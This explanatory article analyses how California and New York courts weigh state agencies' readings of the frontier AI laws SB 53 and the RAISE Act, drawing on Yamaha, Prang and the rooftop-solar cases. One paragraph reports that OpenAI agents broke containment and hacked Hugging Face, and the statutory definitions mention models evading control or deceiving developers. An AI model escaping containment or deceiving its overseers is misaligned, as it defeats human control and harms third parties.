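# How much weight California and New York courts give state agencies' readings of frontier AI laws

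## The two AI laws and what judicial deference means

California and New York each have a statute regulating the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both require large developers to publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from their models, and to follow it. Both also leave the meaning of important words open. When a developer and the state disagree about one of those words, a court may have to decide how much deference, or weight, to give a state agency's interpretation.

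Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments she had agreed on with the legislature. According to the same firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments answered her objection by aligning the act with California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and much of it matches SB 53 word for word.

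### Whom the laws cover and what they require

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) bases coverage on computing power and revenue. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers.

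The amending bill, S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), contains the same definitions. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The policy analyst Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that SB 53 has neither provision.

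Both laws centre on the frontier AI framework, which they define as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds a developer uses to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased models, its response to safety incidents, and the risks from using its own models internally. A large developer must write the framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

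Neither law lists tests that a developer must run, a gap Gluck also notes. Most of the substance therefore comes from the developer's own document, and the penalties are tied to it. In California, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate bill sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same penalties apply to a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. A statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is exempt.

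This arrangement gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that commits to specific tests on specific dates can be penalized for missing one. How much detail the statutes require therefore affects developers' exposure to financial penalties.

### Open terms

Both laws define "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The numerical thresholds leave little room for dispute, but the word "material" leaves a good deal, because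 neither legislature defined it or attached a probability to it. For example, one engineer may consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths material, while another considers it negligible.

Other terms are even less precise. A framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither law specifies how much use is extensive. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

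Suppose a developer's only sentence on outside evaluation says that it uses independent experts when it judges they would be useful. Has it described how it "approaches" using third parties?

One careful reader would answer yes, because the sentence is true, it covers the subject, and an approach can be general. The bill's history supports this reading. The digests collected on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) page show that an earlier version would have required a protocol describing testing procedures "in specific detail". The legislature dropped that phrase and enacted "approaches" instead.

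Another careful reader would answer no, because a framework consists of "protocols", and a sentence that leaves everything to the company's later judgment is hardly a protocol. The legislature found that existing voluntary disclosures were not consistent or sufficient, and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". It also directed that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". On this view, the dropped phrase is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same revision replaced the whole list of required contents.

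Both readers are sincere, but in New York the second has the stronger reading because the statute includes the words "in detail". How much detail is enough remains open. Gluck thinks the change from "approaches" to "handles" may make no practical difference, or may be a modest signal that New York expects more about actual operations. Gluck's comparison omits "in detail", which seems the more important difference between the two texts.

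The incident-reporting duties raise the same kind of problem. In one case, OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state took the position that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Developers must report a "critical safety incident", a term with four branches. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". An escape that hurts nobody can qualify only under this fourth branch, and whether it does may again depend on the meaning of "materially".

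### Who settles the meaning

The developer is the first to interpret SB 53, because it has to write its own frontier AI framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says the law is designed so that companies devise and disclose their own risk practices and government bodies check them. The report lists "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the choices California will make early in implementation, but SB 53 does not name an official to make that choice for all developers.

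A state agency may be the next to interpret the statute. In California, developers send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). In New York, they will send them to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's banking and insurance regulator. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) calls this office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and reports that it opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, 2026. Staff who process these filings will have to form views about what the statute requires, whether or not they publish those views.

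Each state's attorney general interprets the law as a potential plaintiff. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the SB 53 penalty. In New York, Attorney General Letitia James announced in November 2026 a dedicated unit that will lead RAISE Act enforcement, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

If the dispute goes that far, a court decides it, because neither attorney general can impose a penalty alone for a deficient or broken framework. The attorney general must bring a civil action, and the judge must decide what the disputed word means before deciding whether the developer violated the law. An appellate ruling on the word's meaning will also govern later cases.

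The legislature can rewrite the text. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) announced recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Until the legislature acts on them, courts will interpret the 2025 wording.

### What deference is

Deference is a court's practice of giving weight to an agency's reading of a statute. This can range from considering the reading respectfully to accepting any reasonable reading. A court that gives no deference reads the statute as if the agency had never interpreted it. Binding force goes further than even the strongest deference: the agency has made law under a power the legislature gave it, and the court applies that law.

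To see the differences, suppose an agency concludes that every framework must name the events that trigger outside evaluation. The developer with the one-sentence framework disagrees, and the attorney general sues.

| Weight given to the agency's view | What the court does | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reads the statute without regard to the agency | That its own reading is the better one |
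| Respectful attention | Considers the agency's reasons and adopts them if they persuade | The same, with an answer to the agency's reasons |
| Great weight | Starts from the agency's reading and needs a good reason to leave it | That the agency's reading is probably wrong |
| Acceptance of any reasonable reading | Asks only whether the words can bear the agency's reading | That the agency's reading is unreasonable |
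| Binding force | Checks that the agency had the power and used it properly, then applies the rule | That the rule is invalid |

Real decisions do not always fit one row, and judges use phrases such as "great weight" loosely. Still, on the same facts, the developer in the example could easily win if the court gives the agency's reading only respectful attention, and lose if the court accepts any reasonable reading.

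Courts also speak of independent judgment, which means that the court decides for itself what the statute means. A court exercising independent judgment may give the agency's view respectful attention or no weight at all, but it may not accept a reading that it considers reasonable yet wrong.

The usual argument for deference is that agency officials know the subject and apply the statute every day. These two laws lend it some support, because officials at OES and the DFS office will see incident reports and internal risk summaries that are exempt from public-records laws and that outsiders therefore lack. That evidence may well help decide whether a risk is "material", but it helps much less in deciding what an ordinary verb like "approaches" means. Critics of deference add that interpreting statutes is the judges' job, that agency readings can change with each administration, and that a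 company facing a penalty should not have the law defined by the government that is suing it.

American lawyers often discuss judicial deference in terms of two US Supreme Court decisions, *Chevron* (1984) and *Loper Bright* (2024), which overruled *Chevron*. But both concerned federal agencies' readings of federal statutes.

### Four kinds of agency statement

The weight a court gives an agency's view depends heavily on the form in which the agency expressed it. In the example, the requirement that a framework name the events that trigger outside evaluation could take any of four forms.

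It could be a quasi-legislative rule, which is a regulation that an agency makes under lawmaking power the legislature delegated to it. The agency typically publishes the proposed rule and takes public comments before adopting it, a procedure called notice and comment. If the rule is valid, it binds courts like a statute. The developer can argue that the legislature never delegated power over that subject or that the agency skipped a required step, but it cannot win just by offering a better reading of "approaches". An agency without delegated lawmaking power cannot make such a rule, however expert its staff.

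The agency might instead issue an interpretive rule, which states what it thinks the statute already means and doesn't use delegated lawmaking power. The agency would maintain that the duty to name triggering events has been in the statute since the governor signed it and that the rule only explains it, but a court can disagree. The California Supreme Court based its 1998 *Yamaha* decision on the distinction between these two kinds of rule. The agency's label does not settle which kind a rule is, and the two can be hard to tell apart because an agency may describe as explanation what a developer sees as a new obligation.

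Most of what agencies communicate from day to day is informal guidance, such as answers to frequently asked questions, letters to individual companies, presentations, and remarks to reporters. The state's position on the Hugging Face hack, as Pho reported it, looks closest to this. Officials can issue and withdraw informal guidance quickly, often without public comment or much written reasoning. Companies may follow it anyway because few want to be the test case, so its practical influence can exceed its legal weight.

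Finally, an agency or attorney general might first state its reading of the law in a complaint or brief, as a litigating position adopted for a particular case. Courts have reason to be wary of such a position because it comes after the developer has acted and from a party that wants to win. An attorney general who repeats an agency's long-published reading has a stronger claim to deference than one who offers a new reading. Under both AI laws, one official receives developers' reports and another sues for breach of a framework, so the attorney general's reading may lack support from any earlier agency statement, and might even conflict with one.

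New York's legislature gave the DFS office general power to adopt rules implementing the RAISE Act, while California's legislature gave its agencies much narrower powers under SB 53. The two states' courts also use different tests to decide how much weight to give an agency's reading of a law.

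## How California courts weigh an agency's reading of a statute

When the California Supreme Court reviews an agency's interpretation of a statute, it still starts from *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1998), a tax dispute over free musical instruments. Justice Brown wrote the opinion for a five-justice majority. In *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com.* (August 2025), Justice Kruger called it "our leading case" on the subject.

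### Yamaha's promotional gifts

Yamaha Corporation of America, which sells musical instruments, bought some of them outside California without paying sales tax and stored them in a California warehouse with the stock it meant to sell. It later gave them away to musicians, equipment dealers and journalists as publicity. It also gave away brochures. Commercial carriers took the gifts from California to the recipients, many of whom lived in other states.

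California charges a "use tax" on goods that an owner uses in the state without having paid sales tax on them, and giving goods away counts as using them. The statute makes an exception for goods that a company keeps in California only to ship them elsewhere "for use thereafter solely outside the state". The State Board of Equalization, which administered the tax, audited Yamaha and decided that the exception did not apply. Yamaha paid about $700,000 under protest and sued for a refund. It accepted the tax on gifts to Californians but argued that a gift to someone in another state takes place there, when it arrives. The Board argued that the gift takes place in California, when the company hands the package to the carrier. The statute does not specify where such a gift takes place.

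The trial judge ordered a refund, and the Court of Appeal reversed because of an annotation in the Board's *Business Taxes Law Guide*. Annotations briefly summarize opinions that the Board's staff lawyers write in answer to questions from auditors and businesses. The lawyers wrote this two-sentence annotation in 1963. The relevant sentence treats a gift as a taxable use "when the donor divests itself of control over the property in this state".

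The Court of Appeal thought it had to follow a long-standing reading like this one unless the reading was "arbitrary, capricious or without rational basis" or clearly wrong. Brown thought this amounted to "unquestioning acceptance" of one line of staff advice. All seven justices agreed that the Court of Appeal had used the wrong standard. They sent the case back without deciding whether Yamaha owed the tax.

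### Power to persuade

Brown based the rule on the separation of powers. An agency that interprets a statute without using delegated lawmaking power is only giving a legal opinion, however expert, and the state constitution leaves final decisions on legal questions to the courts. Judges must therefore "independently judge the text of the statute" and treat the agency's reading as one of several tools for interpreting it.

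California courts still have to consider an agency's reading of a statute, whether the agency put it in a formal rule or in something less formal. Brown wrote that, depending on the context, the reading may be "helpful, enlightening, even convincing" or "of little worth". It has some presumptive value because of the agency's experience with the statute, but it has only the power to persuade.

Brown sorted those circumstances into two groups, using a scheme by Michael Asimow, a law professor who advised the California Law Revision Commission on administrative law.

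One group of factors concerns comparative advantage, meaning whether the agency is better placed than a judge to interpret the text at issue. It probably is if the wording is technical, obscure, complex or open-ended, or if the meaning depends heavily on facts and policy. It is also better placed to interpret its own regulations, because its officials wrote them and know what would follow from each interpretation. The advantage is smaller when the agency interprets a law it does not enforce, such as the constitution or another agency's statute.

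The other group of factors concerns whether the agency's reading is likely to be correct. A reading gains weight if senior officials considered it carefully, or if it went through notice and comment, which gives outsiders a chance to point out mistakes. Asimow contrasted a regulation adopted after notice and comment with an advice letter prepared by a single staff member. A reading also gains weight if the agency has held it consistently for a long time, or first adopted it at about the time the legislature enacted the statute. Courts give no deference to an agency that keeps changing its position.

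The groups of factors can conflict, since an expert agency may issue a careless reading and an agency with little technical knowledge may produce a careful one. Brown did not rank the factors or set a minimum score, so a judge has to decide how much each one matters to the legal question in the case. This makes it hard for a company to predict how much weight a court will give new guidance. A fixed rule would be easier to apply, but it would give the same weight to a two-sentence summary as to a reading that an agency had spent a year testing in public.

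### What the court took from Skidmore

Brown also relied on *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 US Supreme Court decision in which private firefighters sought pay for the time they spent waiting. The federal Fair Labor Standards Act entitled them to it only if waiting counted as working. Congress had left such questions to the courts, but it had also created an Administrator who studied working conditions, sued employers that broke the law, and published his views in bulletins and informal rulings.

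Justice Robert Jackson wrote that these views did not bind a court, because no statute gave them that effect and the Administrator had not reached them through a contested hearing. But judges could still use them for guidance as "a body of experience and informed judgment". Their weight would depend on how thoroughly the Administrator had considered the question, whether his reasoning was valid, whether he had been consistent, and anything else that gave them "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

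Brown thought the Board of Equalization was in much the same position. The legislature had left the courts to resolve disputes over this tax in refund suits, the Board had not adopted a formal regulation on the point, and its staff had long experience with the tax. The Board's own lawyers conceded that annotations bind nobody, including the Board, and asked only that the court give the annotations "some consideration".

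The California majority followed *Skidmore*, although Justice Stanley Mosk noted in a concurring opinion that the US Supreme Court had by then at least partly replaced it with the more deferential approach of *Chevron*. Jackson's list overlaps with Asimow's but puts more emphasis on the quality of the reasoning. That emphasis matters for informal guidance, which often states a conclusion without giving reasons.

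### Independent judgment and great weight

Many California decisions say that an agency's reading of a statute it administers deserves "great weight". That seems to conflict with independent judgment, which requires a judge to decide for herself what the statute means.

An earlier tax case helps explain what courts have meant by it. In 1965 the legislature began taxing rental payments on leased equipment, with an exception for some existing leases. The tax applied to "a renewal of an original lease entered into or executed after" the law's start date, which left unclear whether the date referred to the renewal or the original lease. IBM, which had leased machines to banks and insurers before 1965, argued that it referred to the original lease, and the trial court awarded the company a refund of about $735,000. The Board had adopted a regulation saying that the date referred to the renewal.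 In *International Business Machines v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1980), Justice Tobriner wrote that this regulation deserved great weight unless it was "clearly erroneous or unauthorized".

Tobriner examined the statute himself, although those words, applied literally, would have let him stop once he saw that the regulation was not clearly wrong. IBM's reading made the reference to renewals redundant, because a renewal of a lease signed after the start date would have been taxable anyway. Another section of the same bill clearly taxed renewals of older leases. When the legislature amended the law in 1967, it used wording that fitted the Board's view. The court adopted the Board's reading only after considering these points.

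The *Yamaha* majority kept one part of this formula and cast doubt on the other. Brown quoted with approval a footnote in which Tobriner had said that judges take "ultimate responsibility" for a statute's meaning while giving the agency's view great weight. But she disapproved language in an older case, *Rivera v. City of Fresno*, to the extent that it conflicted with her opinion. Tobriner had taken the words "unless it is clearly erroneous" from the same page of *Rivera*.

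There is good reason to distinguish giving an agency's reading great weight from upholding every reading that isn't clearly wrong. A judge who does the latter will sometimes uphold a reading she believes is wrong, and then she has not exercised independent judgment. She can give the agency's view great weight and still judge independently if she treats it as strong evidence of what the statute means while she makes up her mind.

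Mosk's concurrence leaves the matter less settled. He wanted courts to use independent judgment but also to give the agency's reading great weight, especially if the reading was old and both the legislature and the people affected had gone along with it. He argued that businesses arrange their affairs around such readings, so overturning one can disrupt many past transactions. This fits the majority's approach, and Chief Justice Ronald George signed both opinions. But Mosk also approvingly quoted an appellate decision that said courts should leave a long-standing reading alone "unless clearly erroneous". The majority disapproved language on the same page of that decision to the extent it conflicted with the majority's views. A lawyer arguing for an agency can still cite Mosk for this more deferential standard, but the majority opinion controls.

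When Yamaha's case returned to the Court of Appeal, Justice Croskey (1999), in *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Bd. of Equalization*, gave great weight to the 1963 annotation and a similar 1967 one, and this time he explained why. Yamaha conceded that the Board had held its view for at least 20 years. The Board was interpreting a tax law that it enforced, and had published the annotations so that taxpayers could plan around them. The legislature had also amended the section twice since 1963 without overriding the Board's reading.

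Croskey then analysed the law of gifts for himself. A giver who intends to part with a gift can complete it by handing it to a third party, and California law presumes that the recipient accepts a beneficial gift at that moment. The record contained no sign that Yamaha meant to keep control of the packages. Courts in New Jersey and Ohio had reached the same result under their own use taxes. Yamaha therefore lost again, and in October 1999 the California Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

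The question is harder when judges give the agency's reading great weight and still think another reading is better. Croskey remarked that the annotations would deserve great weight even if his court read the statute differently, but his court agreed with the Board and did not have to decide which reading would prevail. On Brown's reasoning, the court's own reading should prevail, because the judges have already given the agency's view its full weight by then. If this is right, great weight can decide a close case in the agency's favour, but not a case in which the judges still prefer another reading after giving that weight.

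### Two supermarkets and the word "stock"

The factors counted against an agency in *Prang v. Los Angeles County Assessment Appeals Board* (S266590), decided in May 2024. Justice Evans (2024) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court. The case arose under Proposition 13, a 1978 amendment to the state constitution that strictly limits increases in a property's assessed value until its ownership changes.

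In 2014 a family company, Super A Foods, transferred two Los Angeles supermarkets to a family trust that owned all of the company's voting stock. Four people held nonvoting stock amounting to about 5 percent of the company, and the transfer ended their interest in the buildings. The county assessor called this a change in ownership and raised the assessed value from $5.14 million to $10.28 million.

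The statute exempts a transfer if the owners' proportional interests in the property, "whether represented by stock, partnership interest, or otherwise", remain the same. If "stock" means only voting stock, the trust held 100 percent before and after the transfer, and the exemption applies. If it means all stock, the four minority owners lost their share, and the exemption does not apply.

The Board of Equalization read "stock" to mean "voting stock". The trustees relied on the Board's 1981 regulation, its 2010 handbook for assessors and several of its opinion letters. Evans turned to these only after working through the statute's wording, its history and the policy arguments, all of which favoured the assessor. A neighbouring section, for example, says "voting stock" expressly, so the legislature knew how to limit the word.

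The Board had made the regulation under delegated lawmaking power, but the regulation did not help the trustees because the part dealing with this exemption refers only to "stock". The handbook's editors reproduced one of the regulation's examples but changed "stock" to "voting stock" without giving a reason or citing any authority. The example also involved a company with a single class of stock, so it could not show what happens when a company has two. Evans saw no sign that senior officials had considered the change carefully, and the Board's guide to its publications described the handbook as advisory.

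The opinion letters had similar defects. None dealt directly with the question or appeared to involve a company that had issued both kinds of stock. The Board had told the Court of Appeal that its interpretation was "consistent and longstanding", but the Supreme Court had seen no Board publication from before 2002 that supported it, even though the exemption's current wording dated from 1982. In Evans, the court held that the letters deserved no deference and that the handbook was unpersuasive, and it ruled for the assessor.

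The Board's expertise did not help it here, although few agencies know more about California property tax. When Evans assessed the handbook and letters, she listed only the factors that bear on whether a reading is likely to be correct. Expertise seems to help an agency little unless it can show that someone applied that expertise to the question. The taxpayer lost even though the Board's reading was in its favour, so a regulated company that relies on lenient guidance risks having a court read the statute more strictly.

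Evans wrote that courts defer to the Board's readings so far as they appear in quasi-legislative regulations or are "long-standing, consistent, and contemporaneous". This sentence could cause trouble later because, taken literally, it means an informal reading would need all three qualities to get any deference, whereas Brown had treated them as factors to weigh. The sentence is probably shorthand, since Evans went on to discuss the factors in the usual way.

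### Agencies with special status

Courts long deferred much more to the Public Utilities Commission than to the Board. The state constitution created the Commission, and under a 1968 decision courts accepted its reading of the utilities code unless the reading lacked "a reasonable relation to statutory purposes and language". In 2023 the Court of Appeal used that test to uphold a tariff that cut what utilities pay customers for surplus solar power.

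The Supreme Court reversed in 2025. Kruger explained that in the 1990s the legislature had rewritten the provisions on judicial review of the Commission to match those for other state agencies, except in cases about water companies. The Attorney General argued that the Commission's constitutional status still justified special treatment. Kruger answered that the same constitution lets the legislature decide how courts review the Commission, which it had done. The Court of Appeal had asked only whether the statute compelled the challengers' reading, and it therefore should have asked whether that reading was correct.

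The Supreme Court left the tariff itself for the lower court to reconsider. In March 2026, the Court of Appeal held that it would exercise its independent judgment, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2026). Then, in *Petition for Review* (2026), the challengers' lawyers, Hirsch and Dickenson, asked the Supreme Court to take the case again.

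### A checklist for any agency statement

A court first checks whether the agency used delegated lawmaking power, because if it did, its statement may be binding. The court also checks whether the agency skipped notice and comment that the law required, in which case it may give the statement no weight. For other statements, the following questions cover the factors that California judges have used.

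| Question | More weight | Less weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agency administer this law? | It enforces or applies the statute regularly | It is reading another agency's statute, the constitution or case law |
| What kind of wording is in dispute? | Technical, open-ended, or dependent on facts and policy | An ordinary word or a general legal concept |
| Who wrote the text? | The agency, in its own regulation | The legislature |
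| Who considered the reading? | Senior officials, after deliberation | One staff member |
| Could the public comment? | Yes, before the agency adopted it | No |
| Did the agency give reasons? | It dealt with the text and the contrary arguments | It stated a conclusion |
| Did it address this question? | Directly | In passing, or on different facts |
| Has it been consistent? | It has held the same view for years | It has changed its view, or changed its wording without explanation |
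| When did it first take this view? | At about the time of enactment | Many years later, or only once a lawsuit began |
| How have others responded? | The legislature amended the statute and left the reading alone | Nobody has had reason to notice it |

An agency's reading of a statute as new as SB 53 can be contemporaneous but not yet long-standing, and the legislature has had little time to accept or reject it. Its weight will therefore depend mostly on who considered it, whether the public could comment, and how good the reasons are. Mosk pointed out that a staff interpretation that deserves little deference at first can earn more if it survives "the test of time".

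## When a California agency's regulation binds the courts

A valid quasi-legislative regulation binds California courts "as firmly as statutes themselves", in the words of *Yamaha*, which Kruger quoted in the 2025 rooftop-solar case. A company that objects to a quasi-legislative regulation therefore has to show that it is invalid, and the courts review that claim in two steps.

### Authority and necessity

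The court first decides independently whether the legislature gave the agency power to make rules on the subject and whether the rule agrees with the statute. A footnote in *Yamaha* states this standard and corrects an earlier decision that might have suggested more deference. If an agency could settle the limits of its own power, that power would in effect have no limits, and a rule that contradicts the statute is outside the power the statute granted.

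If the rule passes, the court asks whether it is "reasonably necessary to implement the purpose of the statute". The agency does not have to show that its rule is the only way, or even the best way, to achieve that purpose. Judges check whether the agency's choice was arbitrary, meaning that it has no rational connection to the statute's purpose, and otherwise leave the policy to the agency. Once they are satisfied, "judicial review is at an end".

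Mosk, concurring in *Yamaha*, traced this test to the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how California agencies adopt regulations. The APA also lets a court strike down a regulation if substantial evidence does not support the agency's finding that the rule is reasonably necessary. A court could therefore strike down a regulation even on the lenient part of the test if the agency never explained why it needed the rule.

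Suppose the legislature authorized an agency to specify the contents of frontier AI frameworks, and the agency required every framework to name the events that trigger outside evaluation. A developer could argue that the agency's authority does not cover outside evaluation, or that the rule conflicts with another part of the statute. The court would decide those arguments for itself. If the developer argued that annual evaluations would work better than named triggers, it would almost certainly lose, because the legislature gave that choice to the agency.

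Brown justified the narrow review by the separation of powers, which was also her reason for insisting on independent judgment for interpretive readings. An agency with delegated power makes law, and its rules have "the dignity of statutes". A court that replaced them with its own preferences would override the legislature's decision about who should make the policy.

The two steps are hard to separate because lawyers can describe many disputes either way. Kruger wrote that courts review independently whether an agency has lawmaking authority but may defer to its "reasonable exercise" of that authority. In the example, the developer would say that a duty to describe how it "approaches" a subject rules out mandatory triggers, which is a question of what the statute means. The agency would reply that the statute leaves the amount of detail open and that it has merely chosen an amount. Which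 description the judge accepts may settle the case.

### Express and implied delegation

California's privacy law expressly delegates rulemaking authority on a subject close to frontier AI. In 2020, voters approved Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency and directed it to issue regulations on people's rights to opt out of "automated decisionmaking technology" and to get information about how businesses use it. The law did not define that technology, so the agency had to define it.

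Its regulations cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They apply when a business uses the technology for a significant decision about someone's finances, housing, education, employment or health care. The business must give notice beforehand, explain the technology's role on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The agency's board adopted the rules in July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews new regulations, approved them that September. They took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses already using covered technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the duties on automated decisions.

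An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The agency dropped that language after businesses and some legislators objected that the draft went too far. A court might have upheld either version, since the voters' phrase is broad enough for both. A company that thinks the final rules should cover only decisions made without any human involvement would have to show that the statute requires that limit or that the agency's line is arbitrary. The APA would bar the court from considering the Office of Administrative Law's approval of the rules.

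Mosk pointed out in *Yamaha* that a legislature can also delegate implicitly, by writing a statute in broad terms and giving the agency power to adopt regulations. The agency may then fill in the details, even if no section of the statute lists the one in dispute.

His example was *Moore v. California State Board of Accountancy* (1992). A statute barred people without an accounting licence from using titles "likely to be confused with" certified public accountant or public accountant. The Board of Accountancy, which had general power to adopt regulations for administering the accountancy laws, decided by regulation that "accountant" and "accounting" were such titles. Unlicensed accountants challenged the regulation.

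The California Supreme Court treated the Board's regulation as quasi-legislative and upheld it, even though it resembles an interpretation in saying which titles the statute already covered. The legislature had given the Board a broad standard and the power to make rules under it, and applying that standard required deciding which titles would confuse the public. The court still limited the regulation's reach by allowing an unlicensed person to use those titles with an explanation that removed the risk of confusion.

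Implied delegation is useful because no legislature can list every misleading title in advance. But many statutes contain broad words, and many agencies have a general power to make rules. If those two conditions were always enough to imply a delegation, an agency could turn its side of an interpretive dispute into binding law by publishing it as a regulation. The main protection against this is that courts independently review whether the agency has the authority it claims. For example, a judge can find that the legislature gave an agency power over forms and filing procedures without finding that it also gave the agency power to define who has violated the law. The broad word "material" in SB 53 could support an implied delegation only if an agency also had rulemaking power over that subject, and the act grants such power sparingly.

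### One solar tariff, two standards

The rooftop-solar litigation offers a rare comparison of standards of review because the same appellate court reviewed the same agency decision twice. Since 1995, California has required utilities to credit customers for surplus power from their solar panels. Customers originally paid only for their net use, so utilities in effect bought the surplus at the full retail price. Critics objected that this shifted the cost of maintaining the grid to customers without panels.

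In 2013 the legislature directed the Public Utilities Commission to develop a replacement tariff that would ensure customer generation continued "to grow sustainably". The tariff had to be based on the "costs and benefits of the renewable electrical generation facility", and its total benefits to all customers and the electrical system had to approximately equal its total costs. The Commission also had to include "specific alternatives" for growth among residential customers in disadvantaged communities.

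The Commission adopted the tariff in 2022. It found that the old system had paid customers 3.8 to 5.4 times what their surplus power was worth. The new tariff prices that power separately, mostly according to the costs it saves the utility, and usually pays much less than the retail price. Three environmental groups sued.

In 2023 the Court of Appeal upheld the tariff under the "reasonable relation" test from *Greyhound Lines, Inc. v. Public Utilities Com.* (1968). The environmental groups had argued that the Commission ignored solar power's benefits to society. The court found the Commission's approach reasonably related to the statute and wrote that its standard of review "allows for no further inquiry".

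In August 2025 the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected the *Greyhound* standard for energy cases and replaced it with *Yamaha*. Justice Kruger, who wrote the opinion, doubted that *Greyhound* could still apply once the statutory wording it had interpreted was gone. The utilities suggested that *Greyhound* was *Yamaha* in different words, applied to one kind of case. Kruger answered that, if so, there was little reason to keep it. Her opinion rests on California law and does not cite *Loper Bright*.

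The court also disapproved three earlier Court of Appeal decisions to the extent they relied on *Greyhound*. According to the appellate law firm Horvitz & Levy, the court had declined to review one of them, from 2008, over the recorded dissents of Justices Chin and Corrigan. Corrigan, still on the court in 2025, joined Kruger's opinion.

The case then went back to the Court of Appeal. On March 9, 2026, Justice Rodríguez wrote for a three-judge panel that the tariff was quasi-legislative. The legislature had expressly told the Commission to develop it, and the Commission had spent two years doing so, considering 19 proposals and holding 12 days of evidentiary hearings. Rodríguez still interpreted the statute independently, because the Commission had no power to adopt a tariff that conflicted with the statute.

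The groups cited a dictionary to argue that growth "continues" only if it is uninterrupted, so a tariff that slowed it was unlawful. Rodríguez replied that the legislature had required growth to continue "sustainably" and had regarded the old subsidy as unsustainable. The legislature had also created a transition period for existing customers, which suggested that it did not expect the old terms to last. He concluded that the statute did not require growth to continue at the same pace.

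On two other objectives, the reasoning in both rulings is clear enough to compare directly.

| Dispute | 2023, under *Greyhound* | 2026, under *Yamaha* |
|---|---|---|
| Could the Commission leave out benefits to society at large? | Yes. Its approach bore a reasonable relation to the statute | Yes. The statute refers to the costs and benefits of the generating facility and prescribes no method for measuring them |
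| Could programs the Commission had adopted earlier count as "specific alternatives" for disadvantaged communities? | Yes. Counting them bore a reasonable relation to the statute | Yes. The statute requires the Commission to include alternatives, but does not say that they must be in the tariff itself |

The answers are the same, but in the 2026 ruling the court committed itself to a view of what the statute means. On disadvantaged communities, Rodríguez relied on the grammar of the sentence, and a later Commission could not easily adopt the opposite reading. On the benefits to society, he held only that the Commission could leave them out when it lacked good evidence of them, and he expressly allowed it to include them later.

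He also left the Commission considerable freedom in weighing evidence. Consultants found that the previous tariff for nonresidential customers scored 1.25 on a test of costs and benefits for the whole electrical system, where anything above 1 is a net benefit. It scored only 0.57 on a test of its effect on customers' rates and bills. The Commission gave more weight to the second test. Rodríguez upheld that choice because the statute required the Commission to consider "all customers" as well as the system.

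### Did the new standard matter?

In their second petition to the Supreme Court, the challengers' lawyers, Hirsch and Dickenson, argued that the Court of Appeal had revived *Greyhound* under another name. They said the court repeatedly asked whether the tariff "fell outside" the Commission's delegated authority when it should have asked whether the tariff met each requirement in the statute. They also argued that the *Yamaha* test for regulations comes from the APA, which exempts most of the Commission's rules, and that the court had skipped half of the test anyway. Rodríguez quoted the requirement that a rule be reasonably necessary but never applied it separately.

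The charge of revived deference seems only partly fair. On "continues" and "specific alternatives", Rodríguez worked out what the words meant and gave reasons that a critic can test. On the valuation of solar power, he came closer to *Greyhound*, because he asked the challengers to show that the statute prohibited the Commission's method. But independent judgment can also correctly lead to this result, because a judge who independently concludes that a statute leaves the method to the agency applies the statute by respecting the agency's choice.

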